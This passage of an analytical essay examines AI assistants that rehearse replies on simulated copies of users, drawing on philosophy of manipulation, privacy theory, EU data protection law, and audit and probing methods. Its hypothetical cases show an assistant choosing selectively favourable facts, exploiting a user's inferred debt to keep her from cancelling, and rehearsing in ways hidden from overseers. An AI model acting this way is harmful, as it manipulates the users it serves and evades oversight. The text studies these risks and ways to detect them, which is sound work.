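The covertly shared articles about alcohol were all true, and Susser and colleagues give other examples of manipulation without lies. Minnesota told residents that 90% of them paid their taxes, hoping that the other 10% would conform. Susser and colleagues call this plausibly manipulative, depending on how open the state was about its purpose. In another example, a psychiatrist's advertisement appears only to people who are probably depressed, at the hours when they feel worst. It might contain only the doctor's name and telephone number.

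These examples rest on intuitions about motive, and a sceptic may not share them. A calculation gives firmer grounds. Suppose that there are twelve facts about a loan. If the loan is good, nine of them are favourable, and if it is bad, three are. A user who thinks both equally likely receives a reply with three facts, all favourable. If the assistant had picked the facts at random, the probability of such a reply would be

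$$\frac{\binom{9}{3}}{\binom{12}{3}}=\frac{84}{220}\ \text{for a good loan and}\ \frac{\binom{3}{3}}{\binom{12}{3}}=\frac{1}{220}\ \text{for a bad one.}$$

The reply would be 84 times more likely if the loan were good, so the user should become about 99% confident that it is. But suppose the assistant tested all 220 combinations on a simulated user and sent the one most likely to sell. If favourable facts sell best, it would send three favourable facts whether the loan was good or bad. The reply would then be no evidence about the loan, so the user's confidence should stay at 50%.

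The user was misled about how the assistant chose the facts, although each fact was true. People discount what a salesman tells them because they know how he picks his facts, but they have less reason to discount an assistant that presents itself as an adviser. A salesman can pick favourable facts without simulation, but rehearsal also helps find the three facts that this customer cares about and make the choice look fair. For example, if the simulated user trusts replies that admit a drawback, the assistant will choose a draft that admits an unimportant one.

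The loan case is harder to classify as manipulation under the accounts that focus on reasoning, because the user reasoned well from the facts in the reply and nothing bypassed their judgement. Noggle could still object that the user holds a false belief about the selection. Without an appeal like this to what the user does not know, this kind of influence would not count as manipulation under a theory based only on the quality of someone's reasoning.

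### Four cases

Suppose a user asks how a fixed-rate mortgage differs from a variable one. The assistant tries several explanations on a simulation of the user and sends the one the simulation understands best. The user does not know about the drafts, but correctly assumes that the assistant is trying to explain something. Neither account gives a reason to call this manipulation. The method could still go wrong if the assistant scored explanations only by whether the simulation felt that it understood. It might then send one that leaves out what happens when interest rates rise.

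Suppose a user asks whether to keep paying for a meditation app, and the assistant's maker earns money from renewals. The draft that worked best on the simulated user mentions how well the user slept in March. If the assistant poses as a neutral adviser, it hides its purpose. Even if it is openly the app's sales agent, the user can't see how it chose that argument. Susser and colleagues also count as manipulation some cases in which people know that someone is influencing them but are misled about how.

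On the other account, the verdict depends on why the draft won. It may have won because the user slept well in March, which may be an excellent reason to renew. Or it may have won because it would arrive at two in the morning, when the user was awake and desperate. The sales figures can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Calo raises the same issue when he asks how putting impulse items by the counter differs from texting people an offer when they are at their most impulsive.

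In the third case, someone who is giving up smoking tells the assistant to talk them out of the next cigarette by whatever means work. The assistant finds that a sentence about their father's emphysema works better on the simulation than statistics do. The user asked for this influence and knows its purpose, so it is hardly hidden. On Wood's account it may still be manipulation, because it persuades more through dread than through argument. Noggle might disagree, because dread of emphysema suits the situation. Either way, the smoker chose the goal and permitted the method, so their autonomy seems intact.

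In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) use a related example to argue that people can be manipulated and still be autonomous. They imagine an app called Breakthrough that reminds users of their goals and helps them question social expectations. Cordula, an avid user, stops seeing several old friends and devotes herself to training for a triathlon. She endorses these choices on reflection, so she meets the usual conditions for autonomy. Yet Klenk and Hancock have a "nagging sense" that she has given up too much of her life to the app, and they conclude that it manipulates her.

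The example does not refute the hidden-influence account. Susser and colleagues could deny that the app manipulates Cordula, since she knows what it is for. But the example shows that a request for help can be taken further than the person intended. Cordula wanted help to live by her own choices, and she ended up without her friends. The smoker's request covers only cigarettes, so it would not entitle the assistant to bring up the father's emphysema when selling life insurance.

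In the last case, a user asks for a cocktail recipe and gets a warning they did not request. The assistant has notes about the user's weight, tests several health remarks on a simulation of the user, and slips the most effective one, about calories, into the recipe. This closely resembles the friends' articles. It is manipulation on the hidden-influence account, even though the remark is true and the user may be better off. It probably is not manipulation on Wood's or Noggle's account, because the remark gives the user a relevant fact to weigh. The two kinds of account can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the requested warning and the unrequested one.

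Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms the process of deciding, whatever the outcome, so a manipulative remark can do harm even when it is useful. They imagine a person whose lifelong bad habit disappears one day for no apparent reason. The person would be glad, but also confused and suspicious. A 2023 essay in a collection by Imagining the Digital Future raises a similar concern about assistants that learn which "phrases, tones and timings" persuade people, even when the aim is to help them. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation could be justified in some cases, such as to save a life.

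The assistant could make its unrequested calorie warning much less hidden by explaining that it mentions calories because of something the user once told it. If the user were taking a medicine that is dangerous with alcohol, the assistant should warn them openly, and rehearsing that warning for clarity would help them. But explaining the calorie warning may make it less effective. A system that scored drafts only by whether the user drank less would then tend to drop the explanation, so a developer who wants openness has to require it separately.

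### Comparing the tests

The table applies three proposed tests to the four cases.

| Case | Would the user object on learning of it? | Does it work through reasons? | Whose goal does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a mortgage | Probably not | Yes, if the score measures real understanding | The user's |
| Selling a renewal | Probably, if the assistant posed as an adviser | Depends on why the draft won | The company's |
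| Warning a smoker who asked | Not if it keeps to the request | Partly, with help from fear | The user's |
| Warning a drinker who did not ask | Quite possibly | Yes, if the fact does the work | One that the user may share but did not choose |

The first is the disclosure test, which draws on the idea that people feel tricked when they discover manipulation. It lets the person making the decision judge, but their answer depends on how much they are told. A user might accept that an assistant "tests different wordings" but be appalled to read that it chose draft 37 because they are lonely on Sundays. A fair test would have to reveal the objective and the predicted reactions as well as the existence of drafts.

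It is also better to ask users whether they approve of the persuasion before it happens, since someone whom the assistant has already persuaded may approve because it worked. Klenk and Hancock point to a regress of this kind. One can always ask how a person came to endorse their reasons, and manipulation may have entered at any earlier step. Asking users' digital twins instead might save a company time, but it would bias the answer. In Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, twins were less bothered by targeted advertising than the people they simulated.

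The reasons test suits the sale best because it separates a customer who renews for better sleep from one who renews out of desperation. It is hard to apply to a single message, since most messages work partly through reasons and partly through tone, timing or fear. For a class of messages, though, a company could compare versions that give the same reasons in different words or at different times. If sales differ greatly between versions, something other than the reasons is affecting them. The test also depends on a judgement about which emotions are appropriate, and people will disagree about that.

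The goal test is the easiest for a developer to apply, because someone has to specify the objective before any rehearsal begins. Calo treats personalised influence as a warning sign when the firm's interests diverge from the consumer's. That would identify the renewal message without any theory of what happens in the customer's mind. Susser and colleagues object that this test misses manipulation for the target's own good, and the cocktail recipe shows that they are right. So a company should first apply the goal test to its objective, then apply the disclosure test to any influence that the user did not request, even if the objective is the user's health.

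### If the copy is wrong

The inaccuracy of current simulations might seem to limit the harm, since an assistant cannot exploit a person's particular weaknesses through a model that does not contain them. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, go further and argue that personalised language models are not twins at all. They consider three possible meanings of "twin" and conclude that current systems satisfy none of them. The least demanding requires only that the system's replies be recognisable as the person's in style and content.

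An inaccurate model of a user offers some protection against influence tailored to that person, but little against tactics that work on almost everyone, which an assistant can find without knowing anything about its user. The protection would also shrink as the models improved. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that an accurate model of someone's vulnerabilities may be more dangerous than a poor one if its owner has a reason to manipulate that person.

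A poor model can wrong someone in a different way. Suppose Diego tells his therapist that involving his family would harm him, but the model predicts that it would help. The staff may treat his disagreement as a symptom the model predicted rather than a reason to correct the model. Or suppose Diego misses appointments because his transport is unreliable, and the model records low motivation. It may then correctly predict that he will miss the next appointment but still be wrong about why.

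Such errors can also be self-fulfilling. If the model predicts that Diego will give up on therapy, the staff may become guarded with him. He may then trust them less and leave, and his record will appear to confirm the prediction. Annoni and colleagues argue that the word "twin" encourages misplaced trust in these systems, which would make staff slower to suspect a mistake.

The staff can wrong Diego without manipulating him. They may be open with him about everything they do and still put a guess about his reasons in place of his own account of them. Bonagiri and colleagues call this danger "simulation without participation", because it treats the patient as something to predict when he should be helping to interpret his own case. Often the clinic can fix this by asking Diego, for example, whether he wants his family involved, and giving his answer more weight than the model's. It is harder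 to ask him whether a particular sentence would shame him, because he would have to read the sentence to answer.

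## What a simulated copy does to privacy

Unlike a stored conversation, a model built from one can produce answers to questions the user never discussed, and whoever runs it can ask those questions without the user knowing. Deleting sensitive messages gives limited protection, because the model may infer the same facts from harmless messages.

### From recipes to debt

In an invented example, Ruth has used an assistant for a year. She has asked for dinners that cost less than €2 a head, for help wording a request to move a bill to after payday, and for advice on selling her bicycle. She has never mentioned debt. Suppose one user in ten is behind on bills, and these users are twice as likely as others to make the first request and three times as likely to make each of the other two. The odds that Ruth is behind on her bills are then

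$$\frac{1}{9}\times 2\times 3\times 3=2,$$

or two to one, which is a probability of 67%. The calculation treats the three requests as independent clues. They probably overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the company would still know more than it did before it read her messages.

A company with a simulated copy of a user, Ruth, can question the copy instead of working out private details about her. It can ask the copy "Are you behind on any bills?" a hundred times and count the answers. It can also ask about illness, and Ruth's past requests for low-salt recipes and for help rearranging her Tuesday mornings may affect the copy's answers. To find out how readily she gives in, the company can have the copy try to cancel a subscription and record how many offers the copy refuses. If the copy accepts the second offer in 70 of 100 conversations, the assistant has a reason to make Ruth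 a second offer after she refuses the first.

The company may also act on such guesses without asking for them. Suppose the assistant tests 200 replies to Ruth's cancellation request, and by far the most successful one offers a two-month payment break. That reply may have succeeded because the copy behaved like someone short of money, even though nobody asked about debt and no file mentions it. In Williams and colleagues' training experiments, an assistant likewise learned to target gullible users when the only clue to their gullibility was that they liked red.

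The accuracy of a simulated copy's answers depends partly on how closely the questions relate to the data. Park and colleagues' interviews often provided a basis for inferring survey answers that participants had not stated. But on new questions, the answers from Peng and colleagues' twins correlated only weakly with those of the people they simulated. A language model writes fluently whether or not the data supports its answer, so the company may be unable to tell which answers are inferred from the data and which are made up.

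### Three accounts of the harm

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out her theory of contextual integrity in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that each social setting has norms about who may share what information, about whom, with whom and on what terms. If a doctor tells a patient's employer about a rash the patient mentioned in confidence, the recipient and the terms have changed, and the doctor has broken the norms of medicine. Ruth wrote to the assistant to get help with dinner. If the assistant uses her messages to estimate how easily she gives in, both the kind of information and the terms have changed.

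Simulation doesn't fit Nissenbaum's theory neatly, because Ruth never told anyone that she was in debt, and few people have settled expectations about simulated copies. For new practices, Nissenbaum also asks whether they serve the purposes of the setting. A copy would probably pass this test if it helped the assistant explain a recipe, but it would fail if it helped the assistant wear Ruth down.

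In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that data protection law controls what companies collect much better than what they infer. They propose a new right that would require companies to justify high-risk inferences, which are those that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. A company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are reliable. The person could then challenge the inference.

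Under this proposal, a company would have to justify inferring debt from recipes, and then justify using that inference to sell a subscription. The proposal works better for explicit questions than for rehearsal. A draft's score contains no conclusion about Ruth, so it is unclear what the company would justify or what she would challenge.

In *Predictive Privacy* (2021), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff argues that predicting sensitive information about someone violates their privacy if it happens without their knowledge or against their will, relies on data from many other people, and could affect their wellbeing or freedom. In Ruth's case, the company could learn from users who did discuss their debts which requests people in debt tend to make. Those users may have agreed to share their data, but their data also exposes Ruth, and she cannot prevent this by keeping her own debts secret. Mühlhoff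 therefore treats data protection as a collective matter.

The three accounts can lead to different conclusions about a well-meant guess. Suppose the assistant infers that Ruth is ill and uses this only to suggest that she see a doctor. Contextual integrity may allow this, because it helps with what she came for. Wachter and Mittelstadt would ask whether the inference is reliable. Under Mühlhoff's definition, the inference could still violate her privacy if she didn't know that the assistant made such predictions.

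### If the guess is wrong

A sceptic could reply that a wrong guess reveals nothing. If Ruth's finances are in order, a copy of her that claims to be in debt discloses nothing about her. By this reasoning, inaccurate simulations are good for privacy.

The sceptic is right about disclosure, but the company acts on the guess without knowing whether it is wrong. If 3,000 users have the same 67% probability as Ruth of being behind on their bills, the company will treat about 1,000 of them as behind when they are not. Mühlhoff calls the step from a statistic about a group to a prediction about one person the "prediction gap".

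A false guess can also push Ruth into disclosing private facts to correct it. She would have to reveal her bank balance to show that she is solvent, or her medical history to show that she is well.

EU law already rejects part of the objection. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that the general ban on processing sensitive data, such as health data, applies whether or not the information revealed is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.

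The case is harder when the guess is wrong, nobody uses it, and the company deletes it at once. Such a guess makes no difference to Ruth's life, so it wrongs her only if privacy protects people from the guessing itself as well as from its consequences.

### Rules for the copy itself

Bonagiri and colleagues argue that the copy needs its own rules, in addition to rules for data and decisions. They define a cognitive digital twin as a computational representation of a specific person's cognition that is updated with new data and used to predict or simulate the person's thinking or to act as their proxy. A film recommender usually doesn't meet the definition because it models only taste in films. A chatbot with memory comes closer as it builds up a picture of the user's beliefs, emotional patterns or vulnerabilities.

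A one-off copy made from old records is a weaker case. So is a stand-in such as "patients like Diego", where Diego is a hypothetical patient whose clinic tests messages on a model of him. Both still raise the same concerns when someone treats the output as knowledge about a particular person. The proposal therefore covers a rehearsal on Ruth's copy, and it would also cover a persona of a customer on a tight budget if the assistant used it to predict how Ruth would respond.

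A shadow twin is a model of this kind built without the knowledge or meaningful consent of the person it simulates. The data might come from brokers, workplace monitoring, online platforms or other people. Bonagiri and colleagues think shadow twins are plausible because institutions already hold much of the data, and they see influencing the person as one of the main reasons to build one. Their examples, all hypothetical, include an employer that simulates workers' interest in joining a union. Safeguards inside Ruth's assistant would not stop another company from building its own copy of her.

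They analyse twins under five headings, which apply to a rehearsal as follows.

| Heading | What it covers | A rehearsal on Ruth's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What the twin may do or approve on the person's behalf | None, because the copy only reacts to drafts |
| Autonomy | Whether the twin starts simulations or actions without instructions | High, if every message from Ruth triggers a rehearsal |
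| Access and control | Who can inspect, correct, share or retire the twin | Only the company, unless it gives Ruth access |
| Accountability | Who answers for harm, and who can investigate it | Hard to establish once the company deletes the drafts |
| Availability | Who gets the benefits, who can refuse, and whether scale concentrates power | Ruth may lose the assistant if she refuses, while the company can copy every customer |

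Rules for AI agents mostly concern what a system may do in the outside world, so they would not cover a copy that never sends a message. The clinic's model of Diego cannot act either, but it affects his care because the staff rely on it.

Bonagiri and colleagues would treat a twin as high-risk under any of several conditions. These include an institution using it about a person, a lack of meaningful consent, and the power to shape beliefs, emotions or choices. A renewal pitch rehearsed on Ruth's copy without her knowledge meets all three. The last condition is very broad, however, and could also cover an assistant that rehearses a clearer explanation of a mortgage. High-risk twins would need:

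- separate consent for collecting data, modelling, simulation, intervention, acting as a proxy, sharing and reuse;
- technical and contractual limits that keep the twin to its agreed purpose;
- tests of whether the twin measures what it claims to measure, including across groups and over time;
- logs of the data sources, model version, uncertainty, permissions and use of the results;
- labels on messages that a twin produced or materially shaped;
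- a procedure for disputing inferences, simulations and actions;
- ways to pause, restrict, export or retire the twin;
- independent review in proportion to the risk;
- access to important benefits, together with a real option to refuse;
- limits on how widely institutions can deploy powerful proxies in areas such as employment and politics.

Asking users for separate consent to be simulated, and labeling the replies that result, would change rehearsal the most. Ruth could let the assistant remember her recipes but forbid it to simulate her, and any reply it chose by testing drafts on her copy would carry a label.

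If the company deletes the log of a rehearsal, a hacker cannot steal it and an insurer cannot obtain it, but Ruth loses the evidence she would need to contest the rehearsal. Keeping the log preserves that evidence but also leaves a lasting record of guesses about her. Bonagiri and colleagues would limit who can read the logs and for what purposes, which reduces the privacy risk without removing it.

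### Other people's messages and public posts

Every conversation in a message archive involves at least one other person. Ruth's archive may include her brother's account of his divorce. Her consent to a copy of herself doesn't cover him, but the copy could repeat what he told her, and anyone with the archive could use his side of the conversation to build a copy of him. Building the copy from only Ruth's messages would help, but a message like "Take the spare room until the lawyers are done" would still reveal something about her brother.

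Wellyanto and colleagues used ten years of one author's messages in their Personal Imitation Game. They note that commercial assistants now connect to such archives, and write that the strongest public objection to one of these releases was made on behalf of conversation partners who had never agreed to it.

Developers can also simulate people from what they post in public. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to use language models to predict how people on X and on a Luxembourg news site would reply to a post or article. The models received three to 29 of each person's earlier replies. A larger model also used these replies to write a profile of the person's likely demographics, worldview and style of argument.

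One person replied to a post attacking Skittles that they had never really liked the sweets and now knew why. A model trained on other users' replies predicted "Now I know why I never liked them". Most predictions were much less accurate. This training only reduced the average distance between the model's predictions and the real English replies from 0.420 to 0.397, on a scale where 0 means the same meaning and 2 is the maximum.

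After training, the written profiles became redundant because the models could infer what they needed from the earlier replies. A company could therefore delete the "worldview" field from its records and still have a model that responds to the user's worldview. The study measured how similar the replies were, so it is not evidence that the inferred worldviews were correct.

### One rehearsal under EU data protection law

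Suppose Ruth lives in the EU and asks to cancel her subscription. The assistant loads her history, tests 200 replies on a temporary copy of her, sends the best one and deletes the rest within seconds. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, defines processing as any operation on personal data, including use and erasure, with no minimum duration. Loading Ruth's history to simulate her is therefore processing, so the company needs a legal ground and has to tell her the purposes of the processing.

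In 2018, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that scanning a car's number plate interferes with the driver's rights even if the plate matches nothing and the police delete the record at once. The ruling applied the German constitution, so it is only an analogy for simulated copies.

**Profiling.** The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, for example by predicting their economic situation, health, preferences or behaviour. Predicting whether Ruth will accept an offer fits this definition closely, even if the company does not keep the prediction. This is an interpretation of the text, not a court ruling on simulated users, but the opposite interpretation would be hard to defend. Profiling is lawful if the company meets the GDPR's other requirements.

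**Inferred data.** In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that personal data can include opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. A stored note that Ruth is "probably in debt" would therefore count. But in *YS and Others* (2014), the court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data. Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude from the case law that inferences get weaker protection than data people provide. It is less clear whether 200 scores that exist for a few seconds are personal data, but data protection law covers the use of Ruth's history to produce them either way.

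In 2022 the court also extended the special protection for sensitive data to information that reveals something sensitive indirectly, such as a partner's name, which can reveal sexual orientation. A company that used Ruth's recipes to simulate how an illness affects her choices would probably need her explicit consent.

Ruth's right of access lets her ask whether the company processes her data and obtain a copy. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its guidelines that this right covers inferred data. But if the company has deleted the drafts, scores and temporary copy, it may have little to give her beyond her own messages and a general account of its purposes. If it keeps logs, she may be able to learn more. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that a customer could find out when and why staff had consulted his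 data.

Access requests can reveal how a company's software treats people. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how Uber drivers used these requests to learn about the systems that matched them with passengers, set prices and handled ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated decisions.

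Ruth has an absolute right to object to profiling for direct marketing, which probably includes rehearsing a renewal offer. If the company relies on its legitimate interests for some other kind of rehearsal, she can object for reasons related to her situation, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If it relies on her consent, she can withdraw it. A rehearsal ends within seconds, so in practice she can object only to future ones, and only if she knows they happen.

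**Automated decisions.** Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Choosing the wording of a reply usually won't have such an effect. In 2018 guidance, regulators took the same view of most targeted advertising but allowed exceptions, such as advertising that exploits knowledge of someone's vulnerabilities. A pitch that targets Ruth's suspected debt might therefore have a significant enough effect. The effect would be much clearer if a simulation determined whether she could get a loan.

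The Court of Justice has interpreted these rules broadly in two cases about credit scoring. In 2023 it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 it held that people affected by such a decision are entitled to a clear explanation of how the system used their data. Neither ruling establishes a right to an explanation of an ordinary rehearsed reply.

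Bonagiri and colleagues argue that these rights leave gaps. Someone may agree to a company using their data without understanding that it will simulate their reactions, and they cannot easily correct an inference that exists only inside a model. The rules on automated decisions may also apply too late, because a simulation can influence someone before anyone makes a formal decision about them. Bonagiri and colleagues propose new rights, which are not current law, to know about a simulation, inspect its main claims, contest them and limit its use.

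### Changes under negotiation

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. They are not yet law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should agree its position in February 2027, after which it will negotiate with the Council, which represents the member states.

What counts as personal data is disputed. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that data under a pseudonym may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the person. The Commission wanted to add a similar test to the definition. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that the existing definition already covers identification by inference and that the change would weaken it. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council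 decided in October 2026 to keep the definition and add rules on pseudonyms. The outcome could matter for a company that simulates customers from records without names, but probably not for Ruth's assistant, which can identify her from the account it uses.

Rudl reports that the Council would also let companies cite their legitimate interests as grounds for training AI on personal data, subject to a right to object. This could make it easier to train user simulators on real conversations. An earlier draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), contains an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI systems incidentally. The exception does not cover sensitive data that users type into prompts, so it would not help a company simulate Ruth's reactions from what she had told the assistant about her health.

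The May draft would also make it easier to justify some automated decisions as necessary for a contract, because a decision could qualify even if a human could have made it. This would matter little for most rehearsals, because their effects probably aren't significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

The changes to access requests could affect Ruth more. Turki reports that the proposal could let companies resist requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The May draft focuses instead on whether the company can show abusive intent, for example when someone provokes a refusal in order to claim compensation. If Ruth requested the logs to show that the assistant had exploited her debts, the company would have a better chance of refusing under the proposal than under the May draft.

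## How rehearsal and its effects could be detected

Whether anyone could show that an assistant rehearsed its renewal offer on a simulated Ruth depends on where the rehearsal happened. The assistant may call a separate user simulator, write out her likely reaction in its reasoning, or predict the reaction inside its network without producing any text.

| Form of rehearsal | What it leaves behind | Developer | Outside auditor | User |
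|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate simulator calls | Prompts, predictions and scores in system logs | Can read them | Needs access to the logs | Sees at most a slower reply |
| Written in the reasoning | Drafts and predicted reactions | Can read them | Needs the full reasoning | Sees them only if the company shows the full reasoning |
| Inside the network | Patterns of internal activity | Can analyse them | Needs the model's weights or the developer's help | Sees nothing |

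If the rehearsal happened during training, the training records contain the simulator calls, but an outsider who can't see those records can only look for effects on the finished assistant's replies.

### Logs and written reasoning

A simulator call is easy to recognise in a log. In *Know You Before You Speak* (2026), which covers counselling conversations, the prompt gives a language model the client's current state and the therapist's message. The model returns the client's predicted state, how the client may speak or act next, a one-sentence reason and a confidence between 0 and 1. An assistant could also make such a call just to keep track of its user, so to establish rehearsal an auditor would look for several candidate replies, a prediction or score for each, and the best-scoring one sent to the user. The scoring instructions would reveal the objective. If the assistant used a reward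 model like Hackenburg and colleagues', the log would contain candidates and scores but no simulated reactions.

Outsiders usually cannot see whether an assistant rehearses. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) points out that companies bill customers for hidden text, and proposes a way to estimate its length. An unexpectedly large amount might make an auditor suspicious, but the text could as easily be arithmetic as rehearsal. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) proposes that companies commit to a record of their internal operations that outsiders can verify without reading it in full. This could stop a company from quietly rewriting its logs after a complaint, if the record was complete to begin with.

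When an assistant rehearses in its reasoning, the order of the text can reveal it. For example, the full record of Zeng and colleagues' self-revising assistant would show predicted complaints between successive drafts. To check whether the predictions affect the drafts, a developer could replace a complaint about tone with one about length and see whether the next draft changes accordingly. However, visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers, so a lack of predictions about the user in that text is weak evidence that the model made none.

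### Reading the network's estimate of the user

While a language model processes a conversation, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the user is an adult. In its usual form, it computes

$$p=\sigma(\theta\cdot x),$$

where *x* is the list of activations, *θ* is a list of weights that the probe learns, and *σ* converts the result into a probability.

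Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to show people the chatbot's estimate of them. Language models wrote thousands of conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The researchers ended each conversation with a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and trained probes on the activations at that sentence's last word. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations held back from training.

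The researchers then changed the chatbot's estimate of the user by adding a learned direction to its activations. The chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii. After the researchers set its estimate of the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

The TalkTuner dashboard displayed a chatbot's estimates about its user during a chat and let the user correct them. Nineteen people tried it. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. One man had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Another participant said she would rather see and adjust such an estimate than have it hidden. Most participants were students or researchers, so other users may react differently.

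High accuracy is weaker evidence of an internal user model than it seems. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared TalkTuner's probes with a classifier that saw only short sequences from the text of the conversations. This classifier reached 92% to 98%, and every published score for the probes that read user attributes was within its margin of error. Garg recommends measuring how much of the available room above such a baseline a probe recovers:

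$$U=\frac{\text{probe score}-\text{baseline}}{\text{highest possible score}-\text{baseline}}.$$

A probe that scores 0.97 closes 85% of the gap between a baseline of 0.80 and the maximum score of 1, but only 25% of the gap if the baseline is 0.96. The simulated users in TalkTuner's training data were written to reveal their attributes, so Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal user model. The Hawaii test is better evidence because changing the activations changed the answer, but it shows only that the chatbot can respond to an estimate of a user's attributes, not that it would have formed one about an ordinary traveller.

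Newer results are mixed. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), probes generally beat simple baselines on two conversation datasets, but only in some of the models' later layers. The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, to infer users' attributes from their conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common answer only for gender and English proficiency. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that two models sometimes gave answers suited to the user's age without mentioning age, so the text of a reply may not reveal the estimate behind it.

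Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained decoders to extract a model's beliefs about its user from its activations. One concern was that an assistant might infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce the user's fears. The decoders worked better than asking the model directly, and they also predicted how its behaviour would change when the researchers edited its activations. The second result links the extracted beliefs to the model's behaviour, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot do.

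*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a similar tool for users, called Latent Mirror. If a user asked why the assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and shorter walks, the tool would retrieve the relevant conversations, identify internal features that may be responsible, and let the user weaken the assumption behind the suggestions. It would suit Ruth, whose requests for low-salt recipes could lead an assistant to treat her as ill.

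### A user model is not yet a rehearsal

Suppose a probe shows that the assistant represents Ruth as short of money just before it offers her a payment break. The assistant may have learned that people who are short of money often accept payment breaks and written the offer without considering anything else, which would be personalisation but not rehearsal.

To demonstrate rehearsal inside the network, researchers would need to find predictions of Ruth's reactions to a reply and to at least one alternative, before the assistant had written either. They would also need to show that changing those predictions changed which reply the assistant chose. Experiments on how models plan their own words offer a starting point. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains probes to predict words that a model has not yet written, including the rhyme at the end of a line of verse from the activations at the preceding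 line break. Researchers could train a similar probe to predict the user's next message from activations before the assistant's first word. They would need a baseline like Garg's, because the conversation so far may make that message easy to guess.

Another approach is to make the assistant write the user's turn. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) tested this by having 11 openly available models answer a question and then continue as the user. A continuation counted as genuine if it reacted to something specific in the conversation. When the models always chose the most probable next word, most wrote almost no genuine reactions and often repeated the original question. When less probable words were allowed, the rate of genuine reactions for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 0% to 22% on maths problems. Being better at the task did not raise this rate. The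 largest Qwen model solved 96.8% of these problems, but its rate also stayed near zero when it always chose the most probable word.

The rate rose in a small model after the researchers trained it with CollabLLM's method, although the training never required it to write the user's turns. So practice on simulated users can measurably change a model that no longer needs the simulator. But the test cannot establish whether a model rehearses. A model that can write a plausible reaction may never do so while choosing a reply, and one that repeats the question may lack practice at writing as the user.

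### Matched-profile audits

An auditor without access to the logs or the network can still test for the effects of rehearsal. In a matched-profile audit, the auditor sends an assistant the same request with different user histories and compares the replies. For example, two test accounts could have the same subscription and the same past conversations, except that one history also includes a question about how to delay a bill. The auditor then asks how to cancel from both accounts and records whether each reply opens with an offer or with instructions (framing), whether it leaves out the cancellation link or the final payment date (omissions), and how many offers, deadlines or emotional appeals it contains (pressure). The auditor has to repeat the request on each account, ideally from a fresh copy of its history, because an assistant's replies vary by chance.

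*Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice on quitting smoking that six commercial models gave to 12 personas. Each persona asked each model four questions five times, both with and without an instruction to give everyone the same core facts, for a total of 2,880 replies. Without the instruction, every model named prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. Five of the six models gave fewer facts to personas who claimed expertise. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, covered an average of 4.17 of seven kinds of fact for novices and 2.74 for experts.

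Replies may differ for good reason. American guidelines do not recommend these medicines for minors, so it may be appropriate to leave them out of replies to minors. The personas also differed in several ways at once. The 40-year-old novice was an office manager who smoked a pack a day, while the expert of the same age was a lung specialist who had hidden a smoking habit for years. Yousefi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the differences in replies to age or expertise alone. An audit for targeting should change one detail at a time.

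*ConMem* (2026) narrows the comparison to a single stored memory. It generates one reply with the memory and one without, and a language model classifies the memory's effect as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. The effect might be risky because the memory is private or because the assistant has over-generalised it. *APeB* (2026) controls for the possibility that any long history would change the output. For 500 shopping sessions, it compares the choices a model makes when given the customer's real history, a stranger's history of the same length, or no history. The model did about as well with the stranger's history as with none, and better with the real one, so the gain came from information about that customer.

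An auditor also has to judge each reply with the user in mind. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), evaluators who knew nothing about the user rated health and financial advice as safe, at 5 out of 7. When they knew the user was highly vulnerable, the rating fell to 3. Simply comparing the text of replies can therefore miss cases where the same reply is harmless for one user but risky for another.

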